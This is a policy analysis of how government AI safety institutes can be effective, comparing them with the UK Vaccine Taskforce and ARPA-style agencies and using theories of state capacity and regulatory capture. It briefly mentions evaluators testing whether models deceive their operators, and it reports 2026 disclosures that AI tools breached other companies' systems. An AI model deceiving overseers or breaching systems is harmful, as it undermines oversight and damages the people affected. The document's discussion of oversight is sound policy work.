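# What makes government AI safety bodies effective: evidence from vaccine taskforces, ARPA-style agencies and the first AI institutes

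## What the bodies are and how their success could be measured

An AI safety institute is a state body with technical staff that tests advanced AI and advises government, usually without any power to regulate. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and other governments followed. Private companies build, own and control almost all the systems the institutes test, so these small public bodies have to influence a technology they do not own. People looking for precedents often cite the Vaccine Taskforce, which the British government set up in 2020 to secure Covid-19 vaccines, and ARPA, the US agency for high-risk research.

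### Frontier models and who can examine them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. The term entered diplomacy at the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) recounts that governments there agreed a declaration about general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A model at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it now, and test results become outdated as quickly as the models tested.

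An AI model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs it. Most leading American companies keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access. An outside examiner can buy that access, but only after the model's public release. The commercial version also has safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests, so the examiner mostly learns whether the refusals hold, and much less about what the model could do if somebody removed the safeguards. Examiners need the company's cooperation to test a model before release or without its safeguards. Where giving access is voluntary, the company can legally refuse.

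Open-weight models are the exception, because their developers publish the weights and anyone can download and test them without asking permission. The US testing body, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has assessed several from China, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, according to NIST's list of the body's work.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave several reasons for a state to test AI models even though companies already test their own. Developers had no common standard for the quality of their tests. Most testing took place inside the top companies, and neither governments nor anyone else outside could verify the results. Some tests also need secret knowledge that only governments hold, for instance about weapons.

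### What an institute does

British ministers gave their institute the mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and three jobs. The main one is evaluation, which means setting a model tasks and measuring what it does. Evaluators test whether the model can help an amateur with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, whether its safeguards withstand a determined attacker, and whether it deceives the people operating it. The other two jobs are to do safety research, including research on better tests, and to pass information between companies, ministers and other governments. The UK government said the institute would not regulate, declare any system "safe", or take responsibility for decisions to release a model.

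Araujo and colleagues found similar institutes in Britain, the United States and Japan. Each was a technical body inside government, with a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, sorted the work of such bodies into nine functions. Of the members it covered, only the European Union's AI Office, a regulator that also does testing, was responsible for investigating breaches of the law.

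National bodies also differ in what they are asked to do. The duties listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* include testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, much as in Britain. They also include assessing the AI of foreign adversaries and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", a duty better suited to a trade ministry than to a testing laboratory.

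### Names and dates

Both of the oldest bodies have changed names often enough to confuse anyone reading about them.

| From | Country | Name |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | UK | Foundation Model Taskforce |
| September 2023 | UK | Frontier AI Taskforce |
| November 2023 | UK | AI Safety Institute |
| February 2025 | UK | AI Security Institute (the UK institute) |
| November 2023 | US | AI Safety Institute |
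| June 2025 | US | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| Autumn 2026 | US | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, the US centre) |

The British taskforce, modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce, started with £100 million. Its stated plan narrowed with its third change of name, although the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the institute's work "won't change". His statement appeared in the UK government's press release of 14 February 2025, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, which also ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. The founding paper of 2023 had included biased outputs and systemic discrimination in the list of things to test.

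U.S. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-founded the institute in June 2025 as a centre that the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Safety Institute* page calls "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". The institute had begun without a basis in statute, and CSIS reported that large AI companies asked Congress to provide one in 2024. The institute was renamed a second time after President Trump ordered federal agencies in late September 2026 to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that the order defines the new term by pointing to the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, so it covers the same technology.

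Japan founded its institute in February 2024, and Singapore and the European Union named or opened theirs around the same time. Ten members, including Canada, France, South Korea, Kenya and Australia, first met as an international network in San Francisco that November. The network still had the same ten members in July 2026 but had been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Germany's government formally decided to establish an institute on 8 June 2026, according to Pralle, Frei and colleagues' *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (2026).

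### Two older kinds of agency

A mission-oriented agency is a public body with one defined goal and unusual freedom in how to reach it. An ordinary department must answer for dozens of duties, so it moves at the pace of its slowest approval. A mission-oriented agency gives up that breadth to move faster. The Vaccine Taskforce is a clear example because its central goal, getting Britain doses of a vaccine that worked, could clearly be met or missed. The goal to "minimise surprise" is harder to judge because there is no definite point at which Britain will have become unsurprised enough by AI.

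The ARPA model of research funding is named after the Advanced Research Projects Agency, now DARPA, which the US Defense Department created in 1958, months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. The model relies on expert programme managers, who typically join from a university or company for a few years. Each manager picks a technical goal, finds teams that might reach it, steers their work and stops funding those that fall behind. In most public research funding, by contrast, scientists propose projects, a panel of their peers ranks the proposals, and the winners then work largely undisturbed for some years. An AI safety institute resembles ARPA more in whom it wants to hire than in the work those people do, since it does much of its testing in-house.

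### The four design features

Four features come up again and again when people explain why such agencies succeed. Hiring means the power to recruit scarce specialists quickly and to pay them something near what companies would. In Germany this is a live dispute, and Pralle and colleagues discuss pay and flexibility together with the case for founding the new institute as a GmbH, a limited company. Leadership covers who heads the body, how long they stay, and whether they can reach a minister or president without climbing through layers of officials. (The US centre had no permanent head in November 2026.)

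Freedom to buy means how far a body can commit public money without the usual tendering and approvals. Two devices matter here: other transaction agreements and at-risk spending. An other transaction agreement is a US government agreement that is neither a standard contract nor a grant and falls outside most ordinary procurement rules. It lets officials negotiate terms such as ownership of inventions or payment by milestone, often with firms that would not accept federal contracting rules. At-risk spending means paying for something before anyone knows that it works, as when a government pays a factory to make a vaccine still in trials and loses the money if the trial fails. An AI institute mainly buys computing power and outside expertise, and it usually knows what it is getting.

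A government can give its own agency better pay scales, looser purchasing rules and a well-connected chief, but it cannot guarantee access to industry without passing a law. Unless it does, only the companies can decide which models the agency sees, in which version, and how many weeks before release.

This list omits funding, which probably belongs on it. The US centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Anyone who attributes a difference between the two to hiring rules or leadership has to account for this gap.

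### Output, influence and outcome

A body's effectiveness could be judged by its output (what it produces), its influence (whose decisions that output changes) or its outcome (the harm avoided as a result).

NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American report on a Chinese model, covers, among other things, whether the model could turn a software flaw it was shown into a working attack. The report is an output. If it led a bank's security chief to bring forward software repairs, that would be influence, and the outcome would be a prevented break-in. For a vaccine taskforce, a signed contract for doses is an output. Influence is a manufacturer starting production months before its trial results because the state has agreed to cover the loss, and the outcome is fewer deaths.

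Each step up this scale needs a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened without the body or the feature in question. Counting reports or tests does not supply one. NIST's list for the US centre runs to some twenty items under three names, including assessments of Chinese models, draft guidelines and a joint pre-release test with Britain, but we cannot tell from its length whether anybody acted on them. A company may already have known about a flaw the testers found and scheduled the repair. A high count of tests is also ambiguous when access is voluntary and companies choose what to hand over, because a firm has equally good reason to welcome testers who find what its own staff missed and testers whose findings have no consequences for it. The count can also understate a body's value, since a tester's most valuable finding may go privately to one company's engineers and never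 appear on a public list.

The entry on that list with the clearest path to influence is an agreement to support evaluation when federal agencies buy AI through the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing arm. The agreement is itself an output, but it ties test results to a decision agencies have to make. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, makes a similar point about Germany. Four cities were competing to host the institute, and Wählisch thinks the location matters far less than the mandate and what happens once researchers uncover a serious risk. Good evidence of influence would be a release date or safeguard that changed after a finding, along with a record of what the company had previously planned.

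Outcomes are even harder to measure. Epidemiologists can estimate how many deaths vaccines prevented by counting infections and comparing vaccinated people with unvaccinated ones. It is harder to estimate the taskforce's share, which depends on how much later the doses would have arrived through an ordinary department. The AI harms that worry governments most are rare or have never happened. Suppose an institute cut the chance of an AI-assisted biological attack from 1% a year to 0.5%. That would be an enormous achievement, but ten years without an attack would be little evidence of it, because the chance of that happening would be about 90% without the institute and 95% with it. A test that finds no dangerous capabilities is also limited evidence of safety, because evaluators can underestimate what a model can do, as the UK government admitted at the start.

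Hacking may be easier to measure, since attacks are common enough to count. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*).

### Buyers and examiners

The cases differ most in the state's role. A vaccine taskforce buys a product that firms want to sell, while an AI institute examines products that can be sold without the institute's involvement.

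In 2020, officials could write delivery dates into vaccine contracts because manufacturers wanted the government's order and often its money up front. An AI safety body that tests models only with the company's permission has no order to withhold. If the tests become a nuisance, the company can stop cooperating, and its customers may never notice.

Companies have cooperated all the same, so they must get something out of it. In 2024 the director of the US institute, Elizabeth Kelly, told CSIS that all the leading developers had committed to work with it on testing. CSIS hoped that a good result would become a selling point, as it has for cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes new cars into walls and awards them up to five stars, which manufacturers put in their advertisements. But the car agency is in a much stronger position than the AI institute. It can get a car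 from a dealer, and it also sets national safety standards, a contrast with AI that ABC News pointed out.

A legislature could change the examiner's position by making access compulsory. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI. But a month earlier, days after the companies disclosed the breaches, the White House had settled the details of its own tests of models' hacking ability, and Rozen reported that these would be voluntary.

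All this affects how well lessons from vaccines apply to AI. The Vaccine Taskforce had direct leverage over its suppliers because it was free to buy from them. An AI institute with the same freedom would get its computers faster, but it could not use that freedom to make a company hand over a model. Hiring experts seems more likely to carry over, since a company has more reason to give access to people who might find something its own engineers missed.

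## Theories of why a special agency might outperform a department

The simplest argument for a special agency is that it has fewer approvals to wait for. That would explain why it moves faster, but not why a company that owns a technology would listen to it or give it access. Scholars of the state have offered several explanations, most of them based on industries much older than frontier AI. They disagree on practical matters such as how long staff should stay. Some recommend closeness to industry, which, according to the rival theory of regulatory capture, is how public bodies usually go wrong.

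### Close to companies but not run by them

In the 1970s and 1980s, the governments of Brazil, India and South Korea all tried to build domestic computer industries. The sociologist Peter Evans compared the three in *Embedded Autonomy* (1995), using published research and dozens of interviews with officials. South Korea did best, and by the late 1980s its conglomerates were competing with the world's leading makers of memory chips.

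Evans's explanation is what he calls embedded autonomy. Autonomy comes from recruiting officials on merit and offering them long careers, so that they work for the organisation's goals and don't use their posts for private ends. Embeddedness comes from constant dealings with firms, through settled channels in which the two sides negotiate and renegotiate goals. Evans argues that neither works alone. Officials need contacts in industry to know what firms can do and to be able to rely on them to carry out a plan. But without a strong organisation behind them, they can't get firms to do anything that benefits the whole industry but requires each firm to give something up.

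An AI institute could fail in either way. Career civil servants who had never worked on a large model wouldn't know what to ask a company for, while engineers on loan from that company would know but might not want to ask. If Evans is right, an institute needs specialists who know the companies well but whose careers don't depend on them. The theory would be weaker if an institute with hardly any ties to industry still got early access to models and changed release decisions.

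Evans's theory is hard to apply to AI safety institutes because he studied governments that wanted their computer firms to grow, which the firms also wanted. He expected officials who concentrated on policing an industry, by preventing undesirable behaviour, to achieve less than those who promoted it by helping firms into new markets. In his account, Brazil and India got bogged down in restrictive rules and in running state-owned computer makers. An AI safety institute's job is closer to policing, but it usually has no power to enforce rules.

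Evans also found that states lost leverage over local firms when their support succeeded. The firms grew behind barriers to foreign competition, became strong enough to attract partners such as IBM, and then needed their governments less. The leading AI companies have been in that position from the start, because no AI institute protected or nurtured them.

### Independence that an agency earns

In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2020, first published in 2001), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter studied American federal agencies between 1862 and 1928. According to the journal American Affairs, he defines bureaucratic autonomy as an agency's ability to pursue its agenda even when politicians and organised interests oppose it. His examples include parcel post, the Food and Drug Act and the agricultural extension service, which brought research to farmers. According to Legal Planet's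 *Is Bureaucratic Leadership an Oxymoron* (2012), Carpenter traced these innovations to mid-level bureau chiefs, who often succeeded although Congress was indifferent or hostile.

These bureaus made themselves hard to overrule by building a reputation. They recruited very able people and did useful work across the country, where voters could see it. Farmers, academics and businesses came to trust their competence and public spirit, so a politician who wanted to overrule a bureau had to oppose all of these groups. The variety of allies presumably matters as much as their number, since an agency with only one kind of supporter can't risk offending it.

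On this account, a founding law alone can't make an agency independent, and an institute's early work matters more than its charter. Agencies with a strong record should also survive a change of government better than those without one. A new administration renamed the American AI institute and changed its priorities less than two years after its founding. This might mean that reputation gives little protection, or that the institute hadn't yet built one outside a small circle of companies and officials. It provides no direct service to the public, and most voters have probably never heard of it.

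The Post Office closed many small rural offices, including some run by Republican patrons, and Carpenter took this as a sign of its autonomy. Another scholar, Kernell, argues that Congress wanted the closures and used the Post Office to hide its own support for them. The adambrown.info reading notes on *State building through reputation building* describe Kernell's evidence as persuasive. Similarly, a harsh American report on a Chinese model is weak evidence of the US centre's independence, because assessing the AI of foreign adversaries is one of the duties its government gave it.

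Being obscure may protect an agency too. Kattel (2022), in *Dynamic Capabilities of the Public Sector*, describes a reply to Evans in which Dan Breznitz and Darius Ornston found that key innovation agencies in countries including Finland, Israel, Ireland and Singapore began at the edge of government, where politicians had less reason to interfere and staff could experiment. This is hard to reconcile with the common advice that an agency's head needs direct access to a minister, since a minister who deals directly with the head is also likely to take an interest in what the agency does. An AI institute probably couldn't remain obscure for long if its findings threatened a major product launch.

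### Programme managers and the ARPA model

The best-known theory of how DARPA gets results is about its programme managers. Fuchs (2010), in *Rethinking the role of the state in technology development*, studied the agency's microelectronics office from 1992 to 2008, following four chip technologies and interviewing some fifty managers, academics and people in industry.

A DARPA manager talks to the military, leading scientists and companies, and so may be the only person who knows that several groups are working on the same problem. One manager told Fuchs about silicon-germanium, a material for faster chips. A researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, had brought the manager two data points suggesting that the material's electrical properties could be tuned. The manager asked for a third, got it the next day and sent a small grant. Meanwhile he phoned a scientist at IBM, heard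 that IBM had been looking at the same effect, and gave the company about $2 million. DARPA then required the people it funded to present their work to each other at workshops, so competitors who had never published together heard each other's early results.

The funding also worked as an endorsement. The manager said that DARPA's support persuaded IBM to spend its own money. A professor told Fuchs that the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of basic science, tended to fund areas that DARPA had funded first. So while ordinary brokers only make introductions, these managers also picked a direction and got several groups to pursue it.

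Fuchs's study included a test of this idea. In 2001 a new director, Tony Tether, tied funding to pass-or-fail reviews and cut university researchers' share by nearly half. Fuchs found managers doing much the same things as before, though now mostly with teams led by established companies. Computer scientists complained that the old DARPA was dead, and they would have been right if its strength had lain in its formal rules.

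Her evidence is weaker on whether these habits cause success. Two of the four technologies she studied had already reached mainstream production, and industry planners considered the other two potentially critical. She had no comparison group of technologies that DARPA backed and industry abandoned, so managers may have done the same things for technologies that failed.

An AI institute could copy some of this by bringing rival safety teams together and giving opinions that may be valuable to a little-known developer. One start-up founder told Fuchs that investors will lie about what their company can do, and that DARPA funding gave outsiders independent confirmation. But DARPA could insist on workshops because it was paying, and even then one established computer company said it had shied away from government money. The British institute can also offer only a limited endorsement, because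 it won't declare any system "safe".

Fuchs later joined three colleagues to ask where the ARPA model should be used at all. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2019), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, expect it to suit research that meets three conditions:

- The research serves a mission, such as cheaper clean energy, so programme managers have some basis for choosing between projects.
- The technology is at the start of its S-curve. Performance typically improves slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off, and the ARPA model is for the slow early stretch, when nobody knows which approach will work.
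- The existing innovation system is inefficient, which means that promising ideas go unfunded or don't reach the people who could use them.

Frontier AI does not meet the last two conditions, since it is improving fast and private investors are funding it heavily. Research on how to test AI fits them much better. The methods are immature, and a company that invents a better test for deception bears the whole cost while its rivals share the benefit. So the ARPA model looks like a reasonable way for an institute to fund outside research on evaluation.

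Testing a company's finished model differs from managing a research programme. A programme manager's power comes from choosing and stopping projects, and a tester can do neither with a model somebody else has built. Testers can also tolerate less failure. A research funder can lose money on most of its projects and still succeed if one of them becomes the internet, but a testing body that missed most dangerous capabilities would be doing its job badly even if it found one brilliantly. If this is right, ARPA-style freedoms should improve test methods long before they improve access to models.

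### Skills that take years to build

Mazzucato and Kattel (2020) argue in *COVID-19 and public-sector capacity* that a government's performance in a crisis depends on what it has invested in its own abilities over many years. Germany and South Korea could test widely because they had public laboratories and industries able to supply them. The Indian state of Kerala already had protocols from an outbreak of the Nipah virus. Britain had spent decades contracting work out, which they argue had damaged even officials' ability to write a good contract. They cite as an example the Ventilator Challenge, the British government's appeal to manufacturers to build ventilators.

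Looser purchasing rules alone are unlikely to make a special agency outperform a department, because permission to skip a tender isn't much use when nobody in the office can judge the offer.

Kattel calls this ability "dynamic capabilities", a term from business strategy for an organisation's capacity to combine, build and rearrange its skills as circumstances change. He divides it into sense-making, connecting and shaping. For an AI institute, these might mean noticing a new hacking ability early, reaching the people in government and industry who can respond, and changing what they do. *Market-shaping states*, a 2026 working paper, treats dynamic capabilities as only one of three layers. The other two are legal powers and resources, and everyday administrative routines. A new institute can recruit excellent researchers within months and still have nobody who knows how to get the rest of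 government to act on a warning.

If capability builds up this slowly, a new unit inside a hollowed-out state should disappoint. Britain's Vaccine Taskforce is a good test, since the government that Mazzucato and Kattel were criticising set it up in the same year. If it succeeded through its own work, then either an agency can import capability in a few weeks or Britain had strengths they overlooked. Inferring capability from the taskforce's success and then using it to explain that success would be circular, so researchers would have to measure capability beforehand, for instance by counting staff who had negotiated similar contracts.

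### How an agency could end up serving the companies

Regulatory capture, which doesn't require bribery, happens when a body that should oversee an industry comes to serve it. The economist George Stigler set out the classic version of the theory in 1971, arguing that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

An AI institute's staff may favor the companies they evaluate. Only a few companies train people to build frontier models, so the institute has to hire from them, and its employees may hope to go back. An engineer might help a future employer without falsifying anything, by choosing the milder of two defensible wordings. Shared assumptions can bias evaluations even without self-interest. People who learned the subject together tend to agree on which risks are serious, and an outsider's objection can sound to all of them like ignorance. The institute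 also depends on the company for information, because the company knows its model best and controls what the testers see.

A company could gain from capturing an institute even if the institute has no regulatory powers. A favourable report might reassure customers. If the company cooperates with the institute, politicians can also cite the existing testing as an argument against legislation.

Evans tested a related theory, which he calls neo-utilitarian and which was popular in the 1980s. It predicted that state involvement would produce a comfortable alliance in which officials created privileges, firms collected them and the economy stagnated. Instead, he found economic dynamism and plenty of political conflict in the computer industries he studied, so close ties don't always end in capture. But those firms stood to gain from the growth that officials were promoting, while an AI company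 may lose a great deal from a safety finding.

Embedded autonomy and capture are hard to tell apart from outside because both involve former company staff at the institute, frequent meetings and warm public statements. The difference should appear when a finding would hurt the company's business. An institute that repeatedly got launches postponed, for example, would be hard to describe as captured.

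Comparing an institute's reports on open-weight and closed models is another way to look for capture. The institute can publish what it likes about an open-weight model without losing access, whereas criticising a closed model might make the company less willing to cooperate next time. Capture would be more plausible if the reports were consistently harsher on open-weight models than on equally risky closed models from companies the institute depended on. This pattern would be harder to interpret for the US centre, because several of the open-weight models it has assessed are Chinese and politics could also explain harsher reports.

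### Why a company would agree to testing

A small model shows how much access depends on things an institute doesn't control. Suppose a company is deciding whether to hand over an unreleased model. It gains whatever the testing is worth to it, and it also avoids the risk that a refusal will provoke binding rules. Against this it has to set the cost of delay and of possible leaks. It shares the model if

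value of testing + (chance that refusal brings binding rules × cost of those rules) > cost of delay and leaks.

In this illustration, which uses arbitrary units, the company gains 2 from the testing, would lose 20 from binding rules, and loses 5 from delay and leaks.

| Situation | Gain from sharing | Cost of sharing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% chance that refusal brings rules | 2 + 0.3 × 20 = 8 | 5 | Shares |
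| The chance falls to 10% | 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 4 | 5 | Refuses |
| The chance is 30%, but another government objects | 2 + 0.3 × 20 = 8 | 5 + 4 = 9 | Refuses |

This company would never share for the testing alone, because testing is worth 2 to it and sharing costs it 5. It cooperates only if the chance that refusing would provoke rules is above 15%. If another government's displeasure adds 4 to the cost of sharing, the threshold rises to 35%. An American company dealing with a foreign institute could well face that pressure, because the US centre's duties include guarding against foreign regulation of American technology.

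The institute can make its tests more valuable by hiring better specialists, and it can reduce delay and leaks with ample computing power and good security. When the chance of rules is 10%, the company will share again if the value of testing rises from 2 to above 3, or if the harm from delay and leaks falls from 5 to below 4. Hiring and purchasing rules can therefore change a close decision, but they will have little effect when a company sees no prospect of legislation and strong reasons to refuse.

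The chance in the formula is the extra chance of legislation that refusal creates. If a parliament is certain to legislate whatever companies do, refusing adds no risk, and a company may as well withhold its model from voluntary testing for now. A credible promise of mandatory testing could therefore weaken voluntary testing until the law takes effect. Legislators could avoid this by rewarding earlier cooperation in the law, for example with lighter duties for companies that had already shared their models.

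An institute can also keep its access to models by making testing easier for the company. It can drop awkward tests, keep its findings private and finish sooner. The company's costs fall, it keeps supplying models, and the number of completed tests rises. The institute can move a long way towards capture in this way without anyone taking a bribe or being promised a job.

A company can also agree to only part of a request, by offering an earlier version or three days instead of three weeks, and get much of the political credit while giving up much less. Companies also watch each other, because refusing is riskier when every competitor has agreed and quite safe when none has.

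### Where the theories conflict

The theories conflict most clearly over staffing. Evans favours long careers because they give officials a reason to be loyal to the organisation. The ARPA model relies on experts who leave after a few years, taking their contacts with them and making room for someone with newer knowledge. Mazzucato and Kattel would worry about the experience lost with each departure, and a capture theorist would worry about where the expert works next. All these effects could occur at once, and only evidence can show which is largest in AI, where knowledge goes out of date quickly.

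No one can work out from first principles how likely a refusal is to bring binding rules, or how likely company executives think it is. The executives' belief drives the decision, and they have strong reasons not to reveal it.

Successful agencies also tend to get their advantages at the same time. Within a few weeks, a frightened government hands over money, relaxes the rules, recruits well-connected people and gives them the prime minister's attention. The agency's success is then consistent with every theory in this section. The Vaccine Taskforce had most of those advantages, and the pandemic also gave its suppliers an unusually good reason to cooperate.

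## Official reviews of the UK Vaccine Taskforce

Ministers set up the Vaccine Taskforce in April 2020 because they worried that the civil service did not know enough to secure a vaccine quickly. Kate Bingham, whose term as chair ran from May to the end of the year, has said that the first team consisted of civil servants with little pharmaceutical expertise. Bingham was a managing partner at SV Health Investors, a venture capital firm that invests in biotechnology. As chair she reported directly to the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, and not to the health department or the business department, which housed the taskforce.

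Most of the public evidence on how the taskforce worked comes from official reviews. The National Audit Office, which checks government spending for Parliament, covered the months up to the first injections in *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020) and continued to October 2021 in *The rollout of the COVID-19 vaccination programme in England* (2022). Ministers also asked a corporate lawyer, Nigel Boardman, to review the government's pandemic purchasing, including vaccines, and he reported in May 2021. A public inquiry under the retired judge Heather Hallett later took evidence from people who had run the taskforce. Its *Module 4 Report* (April 2026) covers vaccines and treatments.

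### Who worked there and who decided

By December 2020 the taskforce had the equivalent of about 202 full-time staff. About 80 came from outside the civil service, according to the National Audit Office, so about three in five were officials. The outsiders probably mattered most in choosing vaccines. Clive Dix, a biotechnology executive who later succeeded Bingham, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that he built a small team with technical and industrial experience as soon as he joined. Its job was to help pick the most promising vaccines and check the companies behind them.

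The taskforce found people quickly, partly by informal routes. It asked industry advisers to introduce candidates and took on consultants with health experience for secondments or short placements. By 25 May its steering group had eleven members, including Steve Bates, head of the biotechnology industry's trade association. Evans thought officials needed close ties like these, but they worry theorists of capture.

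Bingham's steering group set the strategy but did not control the money. The main decisions went through a programme board chaired by the taskforce's "senior responsible owner". The owner answered for the taskforce's performance to the business department's accounting officer, the senior official who accounts to Parliament for the department's spending. The government's chief scientific adviser chaired a separate board of expert advisers.

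The taskforce also depended on ordinary public bodies for things that a new unit can't get by hiring. Buying vaccines legally requires a licence and qualified staff. Public Health England, the agency responsible for the country's other vaccination programmes, had both and had to help the taskforce get a licence.

### From 190 candidates to a signed contract

The contract with Pfizer and the German company BioNTech is a good example because their vaccine was the first to reach British patients. The auditors withheld the prices and terms of individual contracts because officials were still negotiating others. Some of the terms below therefore describe the group of five contracts that the government had signed by December 2020.

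Officials began in April 2020 with about 190 potential vaccines worldwide. They dropped any that couldn't start clinical trials that year, which left around 50. They then considered the likely immune response and whether each company could deliver what it promised, which left 23. They started due diligence on 12 of these first, checking the trial data and the plans for manufacturing at scale in detail. Some companies were slow to send their data and a few never replied. An AI institute would probably get more refusals, because it has no purchase order to offer.

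The taskforce did not score the candidates on a common numerical scale, and the auditors noted that this made it harder to compare how it had selected each one. Officials replied that ministers were making decisions as information came in, and that nobody could have compared different types of vaccine in real time. That seems a fair defence of a decision made in the summer of 2020, but without scores it is hard to check now whether the experts chose well or had a strong field to choose from.

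Officials started negotiations with six companies. Because many other governments wanted the same doses, they had to settle not only the price but also delivery dates, advance payments, the right to cancel, and who would pay if a vaccine harmed people. Four of the five contracts gave British orders some form of priority, but none gave Britain any rights to the intellectual property.

The contract then went for approval under special rules. The business department's investment committee normally took four weeks to consider a proposal, but it took seven to nine days for the taskforce's. A new panel of four ministers, from the business department, the health department, the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, then considered the contract. By 8 December the panel had met six times and approved every vaccine contract. For smaller purchases, the Treasury raised the amount the department could commit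 to a single investment from £70 million to £150 million, and the Cabinet Office raised its own threshold for commercial purchases from £10 million to £50 million.

These changes shortened the checks but kept most of them. Every proposal still needed a full business case and an assessment by the accounting officer. The committee's faster timetable saved about three weeks per contract, which is very little compared with the ten years or more that a vaccine usually takes, but may have mattered a good deal more for Britain's place in the queue for doses. The Treasury still took from June to September to approve the department's main business case, and by then the government had already signed its first contract, with AstraZeneca.

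Pfizer's contract followed in October, for 40 million doses. All five contracts included advance payments to help start production and support clinical trials. These payments totalled £914 million, nearly a third of the £2.9 billion the government expected the contracts to cost. If the regulator approved a vaccine, the advance counted towards the price of the doses. If it didn't, the government could recover the whole advance under one contract, part of it under two others, and none of it under the remaining two.

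Many companies also wanted protection from all legal claims arising from side effects. Ministers refused but agreed to cover a range of specific circumstances, on the grounds that the companies were working much faster than usual. Four of the five contracts set no limit on what the taxpayer might have to pay. These indemnities are easy to overlook when judging what the taskforce cost, since they add nothing to spending until a claim succeeds.

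The regulator approved the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December 2020, and a hospital in Coventry gave the first injection six days later.

### The arithmetic of backing several vaccines

In June 2020 the business department estimated the chance of a vaccine being ready, delivered on schedule and successfully deployed at between 26% and 77%. Officials could not tell which vaccine would work, so they bought several. By December they had five contracts and two non-binding agreements, with Janssen and with a partnership of Sanofi and GlaxoSmithKline (GSK).

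Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of these seven candidates had a 15% chance of success, and that they succeeded or failed independently of each other. Each fails with probability 0.85, so all seven fail with probability 0.85^7, or about 32%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − 0.85^7 ≈ 68%.

A government that backed a single candidate would have a 15% chance, so the portfolio more than quadruples that chance. Each extra candidate adds less than the one before. The second raises the chance by nearly 13 percentage points and the seventh by less than 6.

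Real vaccines don't fail independently. Most of the seven targeted the same part of the virus, its spike protein. If the spike protein had been a poor target or had mutated early on, most of them could have failed together. Pfizer and Moderna both used messenger RNA, a technology that had never before produced an approved vaccine, and AstraZeneca and Janssen both used modified cold viruses. A shortage of glass vials or a series of export bans could have delayed all seven.

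In the table, every candidate still has a 15% chance of success overall, but part of the risk now comes from a single problem that would defeat them all. In the second row, for example, that problem occurs in 20% of cases. In the other 80%, each candidate has an 18.75% chance, because 0.8 × 0.1875 = 0.15. The overall chance that at least one of the seven succeeds is therefore 0.8 × (1 − 0.8125^7), or 61%.

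| Chance that a shared problem defeats every candidate | At least one of 7 succeeds | At least one of 12 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 86% |
| 20% | 61% | 73% |
| 50% | 46% | 49% |

The table includes a column for 12 candidates because the department originally planned to buy that many, with an option on two more, before cutting the plan to nine at most. If the risks are independent, going from seven to twelve raises the chance that at least one succeeds by about 18 percentage points. If there is a 50% chance of a shared failure, it adds only about 3, because no number of candidates can raise the overall chance above 50%. This is why the taskforce bought different types of vaccine, since a candidate that would fail for different reasons is worth more than another one similar to the favourite.

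The results were much better than expected from the illustration. By October 2021 the British regulator had approved four vaccines, all of them among the seven. If each candidate had an independent 15% chance, four or more would succeed only about 1% of the time. In the table's last row, where candidates tend to succeed or fail together, this would happen about 6% of the time. The true chances were probably well above 15%, and the candidates probably also succeeded together because the spike protein turned out to be a good target.

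This weakens the case that expert selection made the difference. If the field was that strong, a less expert buyer who backed seven of the front-runners would quite likely have got a working vaccine too. It doesn't weaken the case for paying early, since a buyer who waited for trial results would have joined the queue for doses late.

### What the money bought

The vaccine programme spent £5.6 billion up to the end of October 2021. The taskforce spent £3.3 billion of this, including £2.9 billion on vaccines, and distributing and giving them in England cost £2.2 billion. The figures below, from the two National Audit Office reports, compare what the taskforce had agreed to buy at the end of 2020 with its position ten months later.

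| | December 2020 | October 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Doses agreed | 357 million | More than 340 million |
| Total expected cost | £3.7 billion | £5.8 billion, including a cancelled contract |
| Average cost per dose, with VAT | £10.22 | £15.02 |

The average cost rose by nearly half, mainly because later orders included more of the expensive vaccines. Britain had stopped ordering the AstraZeneca vaccine, the cheapest of those approved. The department had also underestimated costs at the start. It expected each vaccine to cost £294 million on average, but the first five contracts averaged about £580 million.

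Suppliers had delivered 146 million doses by then, and the government had passed 19 million of these to other countries. England had administered about 87 million doses, and 85% of its adults had received two, compared with the 75% planners had assumed. In England, 4% of the supply had gone to waste, while planners had assumed 15% to 20%. The auditors concluded that the programme had given value for money so far.

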